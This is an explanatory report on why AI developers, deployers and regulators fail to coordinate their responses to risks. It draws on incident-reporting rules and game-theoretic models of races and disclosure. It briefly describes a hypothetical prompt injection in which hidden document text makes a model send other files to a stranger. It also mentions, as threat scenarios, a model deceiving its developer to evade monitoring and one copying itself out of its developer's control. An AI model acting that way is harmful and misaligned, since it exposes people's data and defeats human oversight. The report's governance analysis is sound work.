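# Coordination failures among AI developers, deployers and regulators: why they cannot see one another's risk responses

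## Developers, deployers and regulators, and what each can see of the others

A company that trains an AI model, the businesses that build products on it and the authorities that supervise them can all face the same danger at once. The right response for each often depends on what the others are about to do, and usually each has to guess. A coordination failure happens when everyone acts sensibly on what they can see, but together they reach a result when all of them would have preferred another that was achievable. With AI, that can mean a slow or self-defeating response to a fault in a system that millions of people use.

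In a hypothetical case, a security researcher discovers on a Monday morning that a few lines of hidden text in a document can make a popular language model send the contents of other files to a stranger. The researcher writes separately to the firm that trained the model, a hospital group and a bank that both use it to process letters, and the national regulator. By noon all four have reproduced the flaw.

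The firm that trained the model could switch off document reading for every customer, but that would halt work in thousands of offices. It expects the customers most at risk to switch the feature off themselves while its engineers prepare a proper repair. The hospital group expects that repair within hours and leaves the system running. The bank switches to an older version of the model, which has the same flaw and which the firm does not intend to repair because it is about to retire it. The regulator delays a public warning because it would alert thieves before the repair. On Wednesday the firm repairs the newer version and resets the affected servers, which wipes the activity records that the regulator had meant to request on Thursday. By then the hospital's letters have been exposed for two days, and the bank's still are. All four organisations knew about the flaw from the first day,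 but none knew what the other three intended to do.

### The actors and their responses

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer uses a model, usually someone else's, in a product or service. A regulator is a public authority that makes or enforces rules for either of them. Some companies are both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. Cloud providers rent out the computers that developers use to train models and deployers use to run them, so they can notice odd patterns of use and cut a customer off. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, by agreement with the developer or on behalf of a government.

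A risk response is what an actor does, or plans to do, when it learns of a danger, such as delaying a release, cutting off access, warning others, opening an investigation, or waiting. A trigger is an event or measurement that the actor has said will prompt a risk response.

Splitting the work among several actors is hard to avoid. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) argues that no single country or actor can easily cover the whole chain from spotting a risk to handling an incident, and recommends assigning roles according to who actually controls models, interfaces, permissions and applications. In the invented case, each actor depends on the others, because only the developer can repair the model, only the hospital group knows whose letters were in the system, and only the regulator can compel anyone to keep records.

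### Three kinds of information

Developers, deployers and regulators can tell one another what a system can do, what has gone wrong with it, and what they will do about it. Knowing a system's capabilities and failures, even in detail, may not be enough to predict how the others will respond.

Suppose a developer tells a rival that its new model can find and exploit security holes in hospital software without human help. The rival still cannot tell whether the developer will shelve the model for months, offer it only to security firms, or release it within days behind a filter, because all three responses are equally consistent with that capability. Knowing about an incident does not reveal the developer's response either. The bank in the invented case had the researcher's full report and had reproduced the flaw itself, but it could not have learned from the report that the developer would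 repair only the newer version.

How an actor responds to a danger depends partly on factors other than the danger itself, such as what a shutdown would cost, what its lawyers advise, and who has the authority to decide outside working hours. It also depends on what the actor expects the others to do, while their decisions depend on what they expect of it. The developer left the feature on because it expected customers to switch it off, and the hospital group left it on because it expected the developer to act.

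Rules can make some risk responses predictable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, SB 53, that requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anyone who knows the law can predict this notification, but not necessarily what the authority will do after receiving it.

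### What passes between them

**Developer and developer.** Rival developers share some information about risks, but little about how they would respond to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has piloted an information exchange among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It has no category for planned responses. The Forum's *Progress Update* does list "enhanced safety protocols" among the things that members have exchanged, along with collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). These protocols are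 a kind of response, but knowing which ones a firm already uses gives rivals little idea of whether it would hold back a product next month.

Competition law may partly explain the omission, though the Forum does not give that reason. The Forum built the exchange to comply with antitrust rules. A competition authority would probably see little harm in two rivals comparing jailbreaks, but would be much more likely to object if they compared the conditions under which they would keep products off the market.

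People outside the six firms have less access to this information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Eight of the systems had some form of coordination across organisations, but recipients did not by default pass reports on to other groups, and the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Some attacks work on many companies' models, and whoever finds one has to report it to each company separately. These findings are consistent with the Forum's account, because its exchanges are confidential and a survey of reporting systems would not detect them. But developers outside the arrangement cannot count on being told anything, and the Forum had not yet carried out its plans to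 bring in other companies when it published its update.

Developers give deployers instructions and terms of use with a model, but the complaints that come back often lack the details developers need. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, an API, or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a fault, a developer needs to know which version, mode and access route the person reporting it was using. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

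Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of an incident, which may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms are so thinly spread that neither developer nor deployer can detect them until the people affected complain.

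Plans travel even less well than symptoms. A hospital that relies on a model would like to know how long a repair will take, which versions it will cover and whether the developer might cut off access without notice. The developer would like to know whether the hospital can work without the model for a day. It is not even settled whose move it is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for clearer categories of incident to establish which ones concern the provider of a model, its deployer or the target of an attack. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought more than 400 people together to discuss how to manage AI incidents. Its bulletin of that November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something to clarify. ("SI" stands for "super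 intelligence", the term US agencies now use where most people write AI.)

**Developer and regulator.** Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies. It added that these companies' voluntary commitments to share information with the federal government already faced obstacles and would probably not be enough as companies had more to lose by being open. Developers can choose whether to brief officials on new capabilities, but they must report certain incidents by law.

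Developers receive little information from regulators in return. The Frontier Model Forum says incident reporting typically runs in one direction, from industry to authority, and that a body that can receive reports does not necessarily have the capacity to act on them. A developer deciding whether to report an incident therefore cannot tell whether the authority will help, issue a press release or order a shutdown. The Forum also warns that firms will limit what they share if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties. It speaks for the companies that would bear those duties and has an interest in keeping them narrow, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Newer channels mostly carry more of the same kinds of information. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the US government announced in July 2026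 that it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about security vulnerabilities. That information would show participants what is wrong with a system, but not who will do what about it.

Two regulators may not learn of the same events because their reporting rules differ. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same wording. A developer could therefore have to report a deceptive model to California even if it had hurt nobody, while the same event would fall outside the European definition. California might then open an investigation into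 a danger that European regulators had not been officially told about.

Shared definitions would fix only part of this problem. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that the AI Act, NIST's guidance on managing AI risk and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process all lack a coherent framework for coordinating responses to an incident that crosses borders or hits several sectors at once. Coordination is also a problem within countries. CNAS urged stronger links among the American agencies that would have to handle an AI incident together.

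### Mengesha's diagnosis

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam uses the term "coordination gap" for the lack of shared preparation for cases in which prevention fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines the published policies in which leading developers tie safeguards to the capabilities of their most advanced models. These policies focus on prevention: tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for release, and limits on use. Mengesha credits them with clear triggers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but objects that they cover only prevention, and only within a single organisation.

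The argument is that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail in a system this complex, and that a good response then needs several actors, none of whom commands the rest. These actors cannot coordinate their responses because developers publish their triggers without the reasoning that turns a trigger into an action. An outsider may know which test result would alarm a company but not what considerations the company would then weigh. The policies also sort dangers into separate categories, and some cases fall between them. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, which leaves everyone unsure how serious the situation is. In such an emergency, the key people would be having crucial conversations for the first time, or having them without knowing how the others reason.

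Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* by comparing frontier safety policies with China's four-phase framework for emergencies. They found that the core of the policies matches the prevention and monitoring phases, which leaves the other two phases without a counterpart.

However, Mengesha's paper presents an argument rather than measurements. It does not count policies, compare industries that exchange plans with those that do not, or give a case in which a hidden plan demonstrably made an AI incident worse. It also relies largely on public documents, and a developer may well have detailed emergency plans that it keeps private or shares with a few trusted partners.

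American agencies have since asked for such plans. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA, includes among its voluntary measures a policy "laying out intended responses to defined scenarios". This is close to half of what Mengesha wants. But the document lists this policy among an organisation's own technical controls, along with the means to enforce it automatically, and a plan that works well within one organisation can still conflict with other organisations' plans. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's incidents with autonomous AI agents, makes the same distinction between a framework that one organisation states for itself and a standard shared by all the organisations that an incident affects.

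### Why nobody fills the gap

Mengesha's explanation is mostly about who pays for precautions. A developer that slows its work, narrows a product or keeps staff on standby for emergencies bears the cost alone, while everyone else shares the benefit. This encourages free riding, in which developers leave costly precautions to others and still benefit from them. Staying vague about what it will do also leaves a company room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and spares it the embarrassment of publishing a trigger that then causes a false alarm.

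An assurance problem can look like free riding from outside, but each actor is willing to take the precaution, though only if sufficiently confident that the others will too. For example, two developers may both prefer delaying a risky release together to racing, but neither wants to be the only one to wait. If each learns that the other intends to delay, both delay. A free rider who learns that a rival intends to delay becomes less inclined to do so, because the rival's caution slightly reduces both the overall risk and the competition in the market.

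Mengesha attributes the coordination gap both to free riding and to actors' uncertainty about one another's responses, and proposes that actors share their "if-then" plans in advance, for example in a Scenario Response Registry. Sharing plans should help a good deal with the uncertainty, which is an assurance problem. It may do nothing about free riding, or make it worse, unless actors have some other reason to contribute their share. How much the proposal would help therefore depends on how much of the gap comes from each problem, which Mengesha does not try to estimate.

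Confidence in others also takes more than everyone receiving the same information. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The researcher in the invented case sent four separate messages, so the hospital group didn't know whether the regulator had heard about the flaw, and the regulator couldn't be sure that the bank had. A single message with all four addresses visible would have come close to making the flaw common knowledge by Monday noon. It would not have made the recipients' plans common knowledge, and the hospital group would still have waited for its repair.

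## Models of choice when others' responses are hidden

The developer, the bank and the hospital group in the invented case might have left the feature on even if they could have read one another's plans. Whether that knowledge would change anything depends on why each actor is holding back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can distinguish these reasons with fairly simple arithmetic. Much of the analysis uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and the same situation can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one.

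### Four developers and a flawed feature

Suppose four developers have built the same flawed feature into their products. Each must decide whether to suspend it, at a cost of $3 million, without knowing what the other three will do. The harm can work in either of two ways.

In the assurance version, criminals need only one working copy of the feature to mount an attack in which each of the four developers would lose 10, so the developers avoid this loss only if all four suspend. In the free-riding version, every developer loses 2 for each working copy, so when one developer suspends, all four lose 2 less. The table shows one developer's total loss.

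| Number of others that suspend | Assurance: it suspends | Assurance: it carries on | Free riding: it suspends | Free riding: it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The two versions look the same to a bystander. In both, four features are running, and all four companies can truthfully say that they would rather everybody suspended, since each would then lose 3 instead of 10 or 8. Public statements of concern do not show which version applies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern that late-stage AI development could become a race with too little time for precautions. A company that sincerely shares that concern might be waiting for reassurance about its rivals, or might intend to keep going whatever they do.

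In the assurance version, suppose one developer thinks the probability that all three others will suspend is P. If it carries on, it loses 10 for certain, because its own copy is enough for the attack. If it suspends, it loses 3, plus another 10 if any of the others carries on, for an average loss of 3 + 10 × (1 − P). Suspending therefore has the lower average loss only when P is above 0.3.

This condition is harder to meet than it sounds because P is the probability that all three other developers suspend. If a developer treats their decisions as independent and gives each the same probability p of suspending, it needs p³ > 0.3, so p must be above about 0.67. With ten developers, the condition becomes p⁹ > 0.3, and p must be above about 0.87. If four developers each thought each of the others 60% likely to suspend, they would put the chance of all three doing so at about 22%, and all four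 would carry on despite being willing to suspend. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If a developer expects the other three to act together, perhaps because they all follow the same regulator's advice, it needs only a 30% chance that they will follow that advice this time.

In the free-riding version, a developer doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. If it suspends, it loses 3 and saves 2, so it is worse off by 1 in every row of the table. No developer suspends, whatever it knows about the others. Yet each suspension would save the group 8, at a loss of 3 to the developer that suspends, and if all four suspended, each would lose 3 instead of 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

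In the assurance version, a developer that can see its three rivals' firm plans to suspend will suspend too, because it then loses 3 instead of 10. In the free-riding version, it will carry on despite seeing the same plans, because it loses 2 by carrying on and 3 by suspending. Seeing rivals' plans can therefore be enough to solve the assurance problem, but solving free riding requires changing the losses, for example with a fine of more than 1 for carrying on. Even in the assurance version, seeing the plans helps only if all three rivals plan to suspend, because a developer that sees one planning to carry on will sensibly do the same.

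*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how a similar shortfall can persist when nothing is hidden. It models an AI supply chain in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing deployers. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each deployer over the access fee. The deployers add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Everyone knows all the earlier moves before acting. The developer's training makes the model safer for every deployer, and the deployers bear the cost of accidents, but the developer recovers only the part of that benefit it can win in fees. It may therefore spend less than would be best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. Deployers generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profits, because part of what each gains from a safer product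 comes at its rivals' expense. The analysis is limited to lower-impact errors, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and does not cover catastrophes.

### Protection that others can spoil

In the assurance version, a single holdout makes everyone else's precaution worthless, but many real precautions keep part of their value when others neglect theirs. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes such cases, with airlines as its main example. An airline can screen the bags that passengers check in with it, but at the time every airline except El Al accepted bags from other carriers without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the system in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

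Suppose there are two airlines, with risks set unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. Losing a plane costs 1,000, a second bomb adds nothing to the loss, and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening removes a 20% chance of losing 1,000, so it is worth 200 and the airline pays for it. If the other airline does not screen, screening is worth only 180, because one time in ten the other's bomb would destroy the plane anyway, so the airline does not screen either. There are two equilibria. Either both airlines screen and each loses 185, or neither does and each loses 280 on average.

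Whether the airlines face an assurance problem or free riding can depend on the price of screening alone. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. Between 180 and 200, they have an assurance problem. Between 200 and 280, they have a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain if both screened, but neither will, even if it knows that the other is going to. A more expensive scanner could therefore turn a problem that visibility can solve into one that it can't. A higher price also calls for a larger fine to make screening the better choice whatever the other airline does. The fine for not screening has to be just over 5 at a price of 185, but more than 70 at a price of 250.

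*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race in which the size of the danger matters in a similar way. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and that chance can rise as the gap widens. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing, in which the leader holds back until safety catches up, is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, which is the assurance problem again. Faster safety research favours pacing, but it does not rule out racing even when it advances almost as fast as the firms can.

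Two firms that read each other's intentions correctly may therefore still fail to coordinate because they disagree about the danger. A firm that thinks the risk is low will race even when it expects its rival to pause.

Restraint is harder when firms see each other's actions only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is more difficult to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The firm that stops first suffers for as long as its rival keeps going, and in one equilibrium both race forever.

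The effect of the number of actors also depends on how the danger spreads. Because a bomb can explode on only one plane, going from two airlines to ten raises the price below which an airline screens regardless of what the others do only from 180 to 180.9. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the rest. With the same probabilities and ten machines, an owner surrounded by unprotected machines would pay only about 77 for protection, and this figure approaches zero as the network grows. Companies whose AI systems exchange documents are more like the computer network than the airlines, because an attacker can copy a poisoned document to all of them.

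### How a few adopters can tip the rest

When there are two equilibria, a few actors may be enough to move everyone from the bad one to the good one. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), a later and more general treatment, gives an example with three airlines. Two small carriers could each screen their bags for 85. The third carrier passes on far more danger to the others, and screening would cost it 200. While the third does not screen, screening is worth at most 63 to a small carrier if the other small carrier is not screening either, so neither pays for it. Once the third screens, the figure rises to 90, and both small carriers choose to screen.

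All three are better off afterwards. The small carriers' expected losses fall from 433 to 85 each, and the third carrier's from 352 to 200. But the third carrier would not have started screening if it had taken the others' behaviour as fixed, since screening alone was worth only 162 to it. Heal and Kunreuther suppose that a government or an industry association forces it to screen, and they note that the small carriers could profitably pay it to go first. If the third carrier expected the other two to follow, it would screen without being forced or paid. The other two would have to be able to see that it had started, though, because screening in secret would make them safer without giving them any reason to join in.

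Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group that can tip everyone else into changing a minimum critical coalition. Under their assumptions, it consists of the actors who impose the most risk on the others, who may not be the ones most willing to change. It is also the cheapest group to subsidise.

Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took the transfers between 122 airlines from 35,362 actual reservations made on one day in August 2002, and simulated how each airline would adjust its spending on screening. The smaller carriers soon settled on full screening. The largest settled on none, because they received so many bags from others that their own screening brought them little benefit. When Kearns and Ortiz fixed the three largest at full screening, all the rest eventually followed. They chose the probability of a bomb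 and the cost of screening for illustration, so although the simulation shows that a network with real transfer patterns can tip into full screening, it doesn't show that the airline industry would have.

Some precautions cannot spread this way. A fully effective vaccine protects people whatever their neighbours do, so each further vaccination leaves the remaining people with less reason to get one. Research that others can copy has the same effect, because a company can wait for a rival's discovery. In both cases Heal and Kunreuther find a single equilibrium and no possibility of tipping. If a developer announces that it is working on a better way to detect jailbreaks and will publish the method, its competitors may well spend less on their own detection research.

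Tipping also requires that a second disaster add less loss than the first. If losses accumulate, a precaution against one's own bombs is worth the same however many arrive from elsewhere, so nobody's decision affects anybody else's incentive. Some AI harms accumulate this way. If a hospital leaks a thousand letters through its own fault and another thousand through a partner's, the total is two thousand. A loss of public trust severe enough to close a whole service is closer to the airline case, because it can happen only once.

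### Why a private message may not be enough

In the assurance arithmetic, each developer's confidence in the others is taken as given. Developers could try to raise that confidence by sending messages, but Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that in theory two parties can exchange any number of private messages and still fail to act together. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, presents a slightly altered version of the game.

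Two generals face an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If both attack a weak enemy, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 2, and one who stays put gets 0. A general should therefore attack only if more than two-thirds sure that the enemy is weak and the other general will attack too.

Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, the first general's computer automatically sends a message to the second general's, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say one in ten, and the exchange stops when one is lost. The generals then decide, each knowing only how many messages their own computer has sent.

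1. If the enemy is strong, the first general stays put and no message goes out.
2. If the second general has received nothing, the enemy is probably strong, since a lost message accounts for only one such silence in eleven. The second general stays put.
3. Suppose the first general knows that the enemy is weak but has received no confirmation. Either the message got lost or the confirmation did. The message is slightly the likelier of the two, at about 53%, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, the second general has received nothing and will stay put. That leaves at most a 47% chance of a joint attack, well short of two-thirds, so the first general stays put.
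4. Suppose the second general has received the message, but nothing has come back after the confirmation. There is again a 53% chance that the last message sent got lost. In that case the first general is waiting for a confirmation and will stay put, so the second general stays put as well.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. After a hundred confirmations, each general knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels, but still neither attacks. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

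The result does not depend on having only two players or on the artificial timing of the messages. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, it also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A regulator that meets separately with developers, cloud providers and hospitals may therefore achieve less than it would by holding one call with all of them.

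Whether a single message is enough for coordination depends on the payoffs, however. Each general needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will act, and an unanswered message leaves its sender less than half sure. Two developers with the costs of the assurance version, 3 for suspending and 10 for the harm, need only be 30% sure of each other, so they could coordinate on a single message. Coordination is harder with four developers. A developer that wrote separately to the other three and heard back from none would put the chance that all three had received its message at about 11%, again assuming that one message in ten gets lost.

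A more basic objection is that real people do not reason through so many levels. Rubinstein doubted that real generals would behave this way, because the proof uses mathematical induction and human beings do not. Strzalecki built this objection into a model in which each player can carry out only a limited number of steps of reasoning and believes that others can carry out fewer. The simplest players act without any strategy, the next simplest respond to them, and so on, so the simplest players' behaviour influences everyone's. Under fairly general assumptions, there is then some finite number of messages after which every player attacks, even if a few players can reason without limit.

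Strzalecki also cites an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which people coordinated at first, but needed more messages each time they replayed the game, until they could no longer coordinate. If the same happens outside the laboratory, firms that deal with one another often, and whose lawyers look for the weak point in every assurance, may behave more like Rubinstein's generals than strangers in a first emergency would.

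### Why firms stay vague

Better channels are of little use if firms do not want to state their plans. Mengesha gives two reasons why they might not. Firms want to keep room to bargain, and managers resist written triggers that would expose their trade-offs and limit their discretion. Mengesha cites other work for both motives but does not model them. One of the cited works, *Strategic ambiguity*, a systematic review by Selivanovskikh, Giardino and colleagues (2025), lists flexibility, influence over others, and reputational and legal protection among the aims of deliberate vagueness in organisations. The review supports the idea that organisations have such motives but does not measure their strength among AI developers.

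A small change to the assurance version shows how the bargaining motive could work. Suppose the criminals need two working copies of the feature, so that any three suspensions are enough to prevent the attack. Each developer would now most like to keep its feature running while the other three suspend, because it would then lose nothing. A developer that publishes a firm plan to suspend gives up that chance. If it can instead convince the others that it will never suspend, they face an assurance problem among three, in which each loses 3 if they all suspend and 10 otherwise. They may well suspend. But if two of the four developers try this, the attack goes ahead and everyone loses 10. Clear plans would have prevented this, but each developer had a reason to avoid being the first to give one.

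In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) model why parties to a contract might leave discretion in it on purpose. They argue that when the parties cannot verify some part of what one of them does, it is often best to leave other obligations unspecified, even ones that they could verify. Sanga, in a later study with the same title, explains that the contract gives one party discretion because the other's performance is partly unverifiable. For example, a developer may suspect, but be unable to prove, that a hospital monitors the developer's AI system carelessly. If the contract lets the developer restrict access at its own discretion, the hospital has a reason to take care.

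This only partly supports Mengesha's point about discretion. Bernheim and Whinston describe vagueness that is part of a well-designed contract between the parties, whereas Mengesha is concerned with vagueness that suits one company and leaves everyone else unsure what it will do. A clause can work well for the developer and the hospital even if the regulator cannot learn from it what either will do in an emergency.

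Legal exposure is a plausible motive here, but only an asserted one. A developer that publishes a trigger and then fails to act on it gives a future plaintiff a written standard to hold it to. A promise of "appropriate measures" gives the plaintiff much less to use. But a developer that followed a published plan could cite it in its defence, so publishing could either increase or reduce legal exposure.

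If publishing does carry a legal risk, disclosure can become an assurance problem too. In the original assurance version, each developer gains 7 when all four suspend. Suppose that all four will suspend only if each has published a firm plan, and that publishing adds 2 to a developer's expected legal costs. Each would gain 5 if all four published, but a developer that published while another stayed silent would lose 2. A developer would therefore publish only if it thought the chance that the other three would all publish was above two in seven (about 0.29).

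## Models of when disclosure helps and when it harms

Disclosure can make a danger worse even when the discloser loses nothing by it. In some models of technology races, rivals who learn more about each other take fewer precautions, while in others the same knowledge lets them slow down together. The effect depends largely on what they learn, whether they can still react to it, and whether they believe it.

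### Races in which rivals learn each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a common maximum. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

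A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two teams with an enmity of 1 when they know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

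| Maximum capability | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. If the maximum possible capability is already high, doubling it cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter, but only halves the chance that they are close in capability.

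Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, and winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it. Conceding is also worth 0.2, because the leader has a 50% chance of success and the second team values that success at 0.4. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would lower its own safety enough to overtake it. The leader therefore stays at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

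Less hostile teams can benefit from knowing more. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and keeping it private otherwise. In their model, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. This is hard to turn into advice because a developer that never measures what its AI system can do cannot tell which safeguards the system needs, a problem their model leaves out.

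*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same set-up, with two states racing for a military technology. A higher score now improves a state's odds but no longer guarantees victory. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. At 6, the same lead gives it a 65% chance, and at very high values it wins almost every time.

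Public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less when they find they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead when they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with high enmity in which public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. They therefore agree with Armstrong and colleagues about bitter races in which small leads decide the outcome, but not about races in which luck plays a large part.

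The paper illustrates the two effects with historical cases. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. The United States revived a delayed satellite project and reached orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

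It is unclear where AI developers fall on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most new language models are. But both models assume that a single winner takes the whole prize, whereas several AI developers now sell competing products. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a wide gap in performance raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Revealing a wide gap therefore may not calm a race.

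### Races in which rivals can still react

In both of those models, competitors choose their level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, firms can change speed at any time, and openness about capabilities helps them hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, they can keep holding back only if the delay before a rival finds out about a new model is below some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten this delay. When the danger is low, firms can't keep holding back however open they are. When it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay. Racing together also remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

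In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm observes its rival's decision to stop, which is closer to a risk response than to a capability. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is of a type that will never stop. The firms can coordinate by both stopping at a set time, or by one stopping first and relying on the other to follow. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival learns of the stop sooner. But it undermines a joint stop, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting.

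A partial improvement in transparency can therefore do harm. In one of the paper's numerical cases, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a rival's actions takes more than 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, a joint stop is still an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The units do not correspond to days or months, and the pattern appears only at certain levels of trust, but it is a reason to doubt that reporting a rival's actions somewhat faster always helps.

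Rivals cannot disclose their plans in any of these models. Allowing them to do so in Armstrong and colleagues' race makes a large difference, but only if the plans are binding. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the outcome is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.2 to the second team. If both could bind themselves to full safety, the leader would win without any risk of disaster, and these values would double to 1 and 0.4. But if the second team merely announced full safety, it could quietly lower its safety level to just under 0.7, win the race and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.4. The leader would expect this and ignore the announcement.

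In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence if the market is large enough, even though achieving it has a negative expected value. A firm would still race if it learned that its rivals regret the race too. Here too, devices that commit firms to a course of action are among the measures that can improve the outcome in some circumstances.

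### A public estimate that everyone leans on

Regulators and industry bodies can also publish their own estimates of a danger. Each firm can use such an estimate to judge both the danger and what other firms are likely to do, because they have read it too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show how the harm from the second use can outweigh the benefit of the first.

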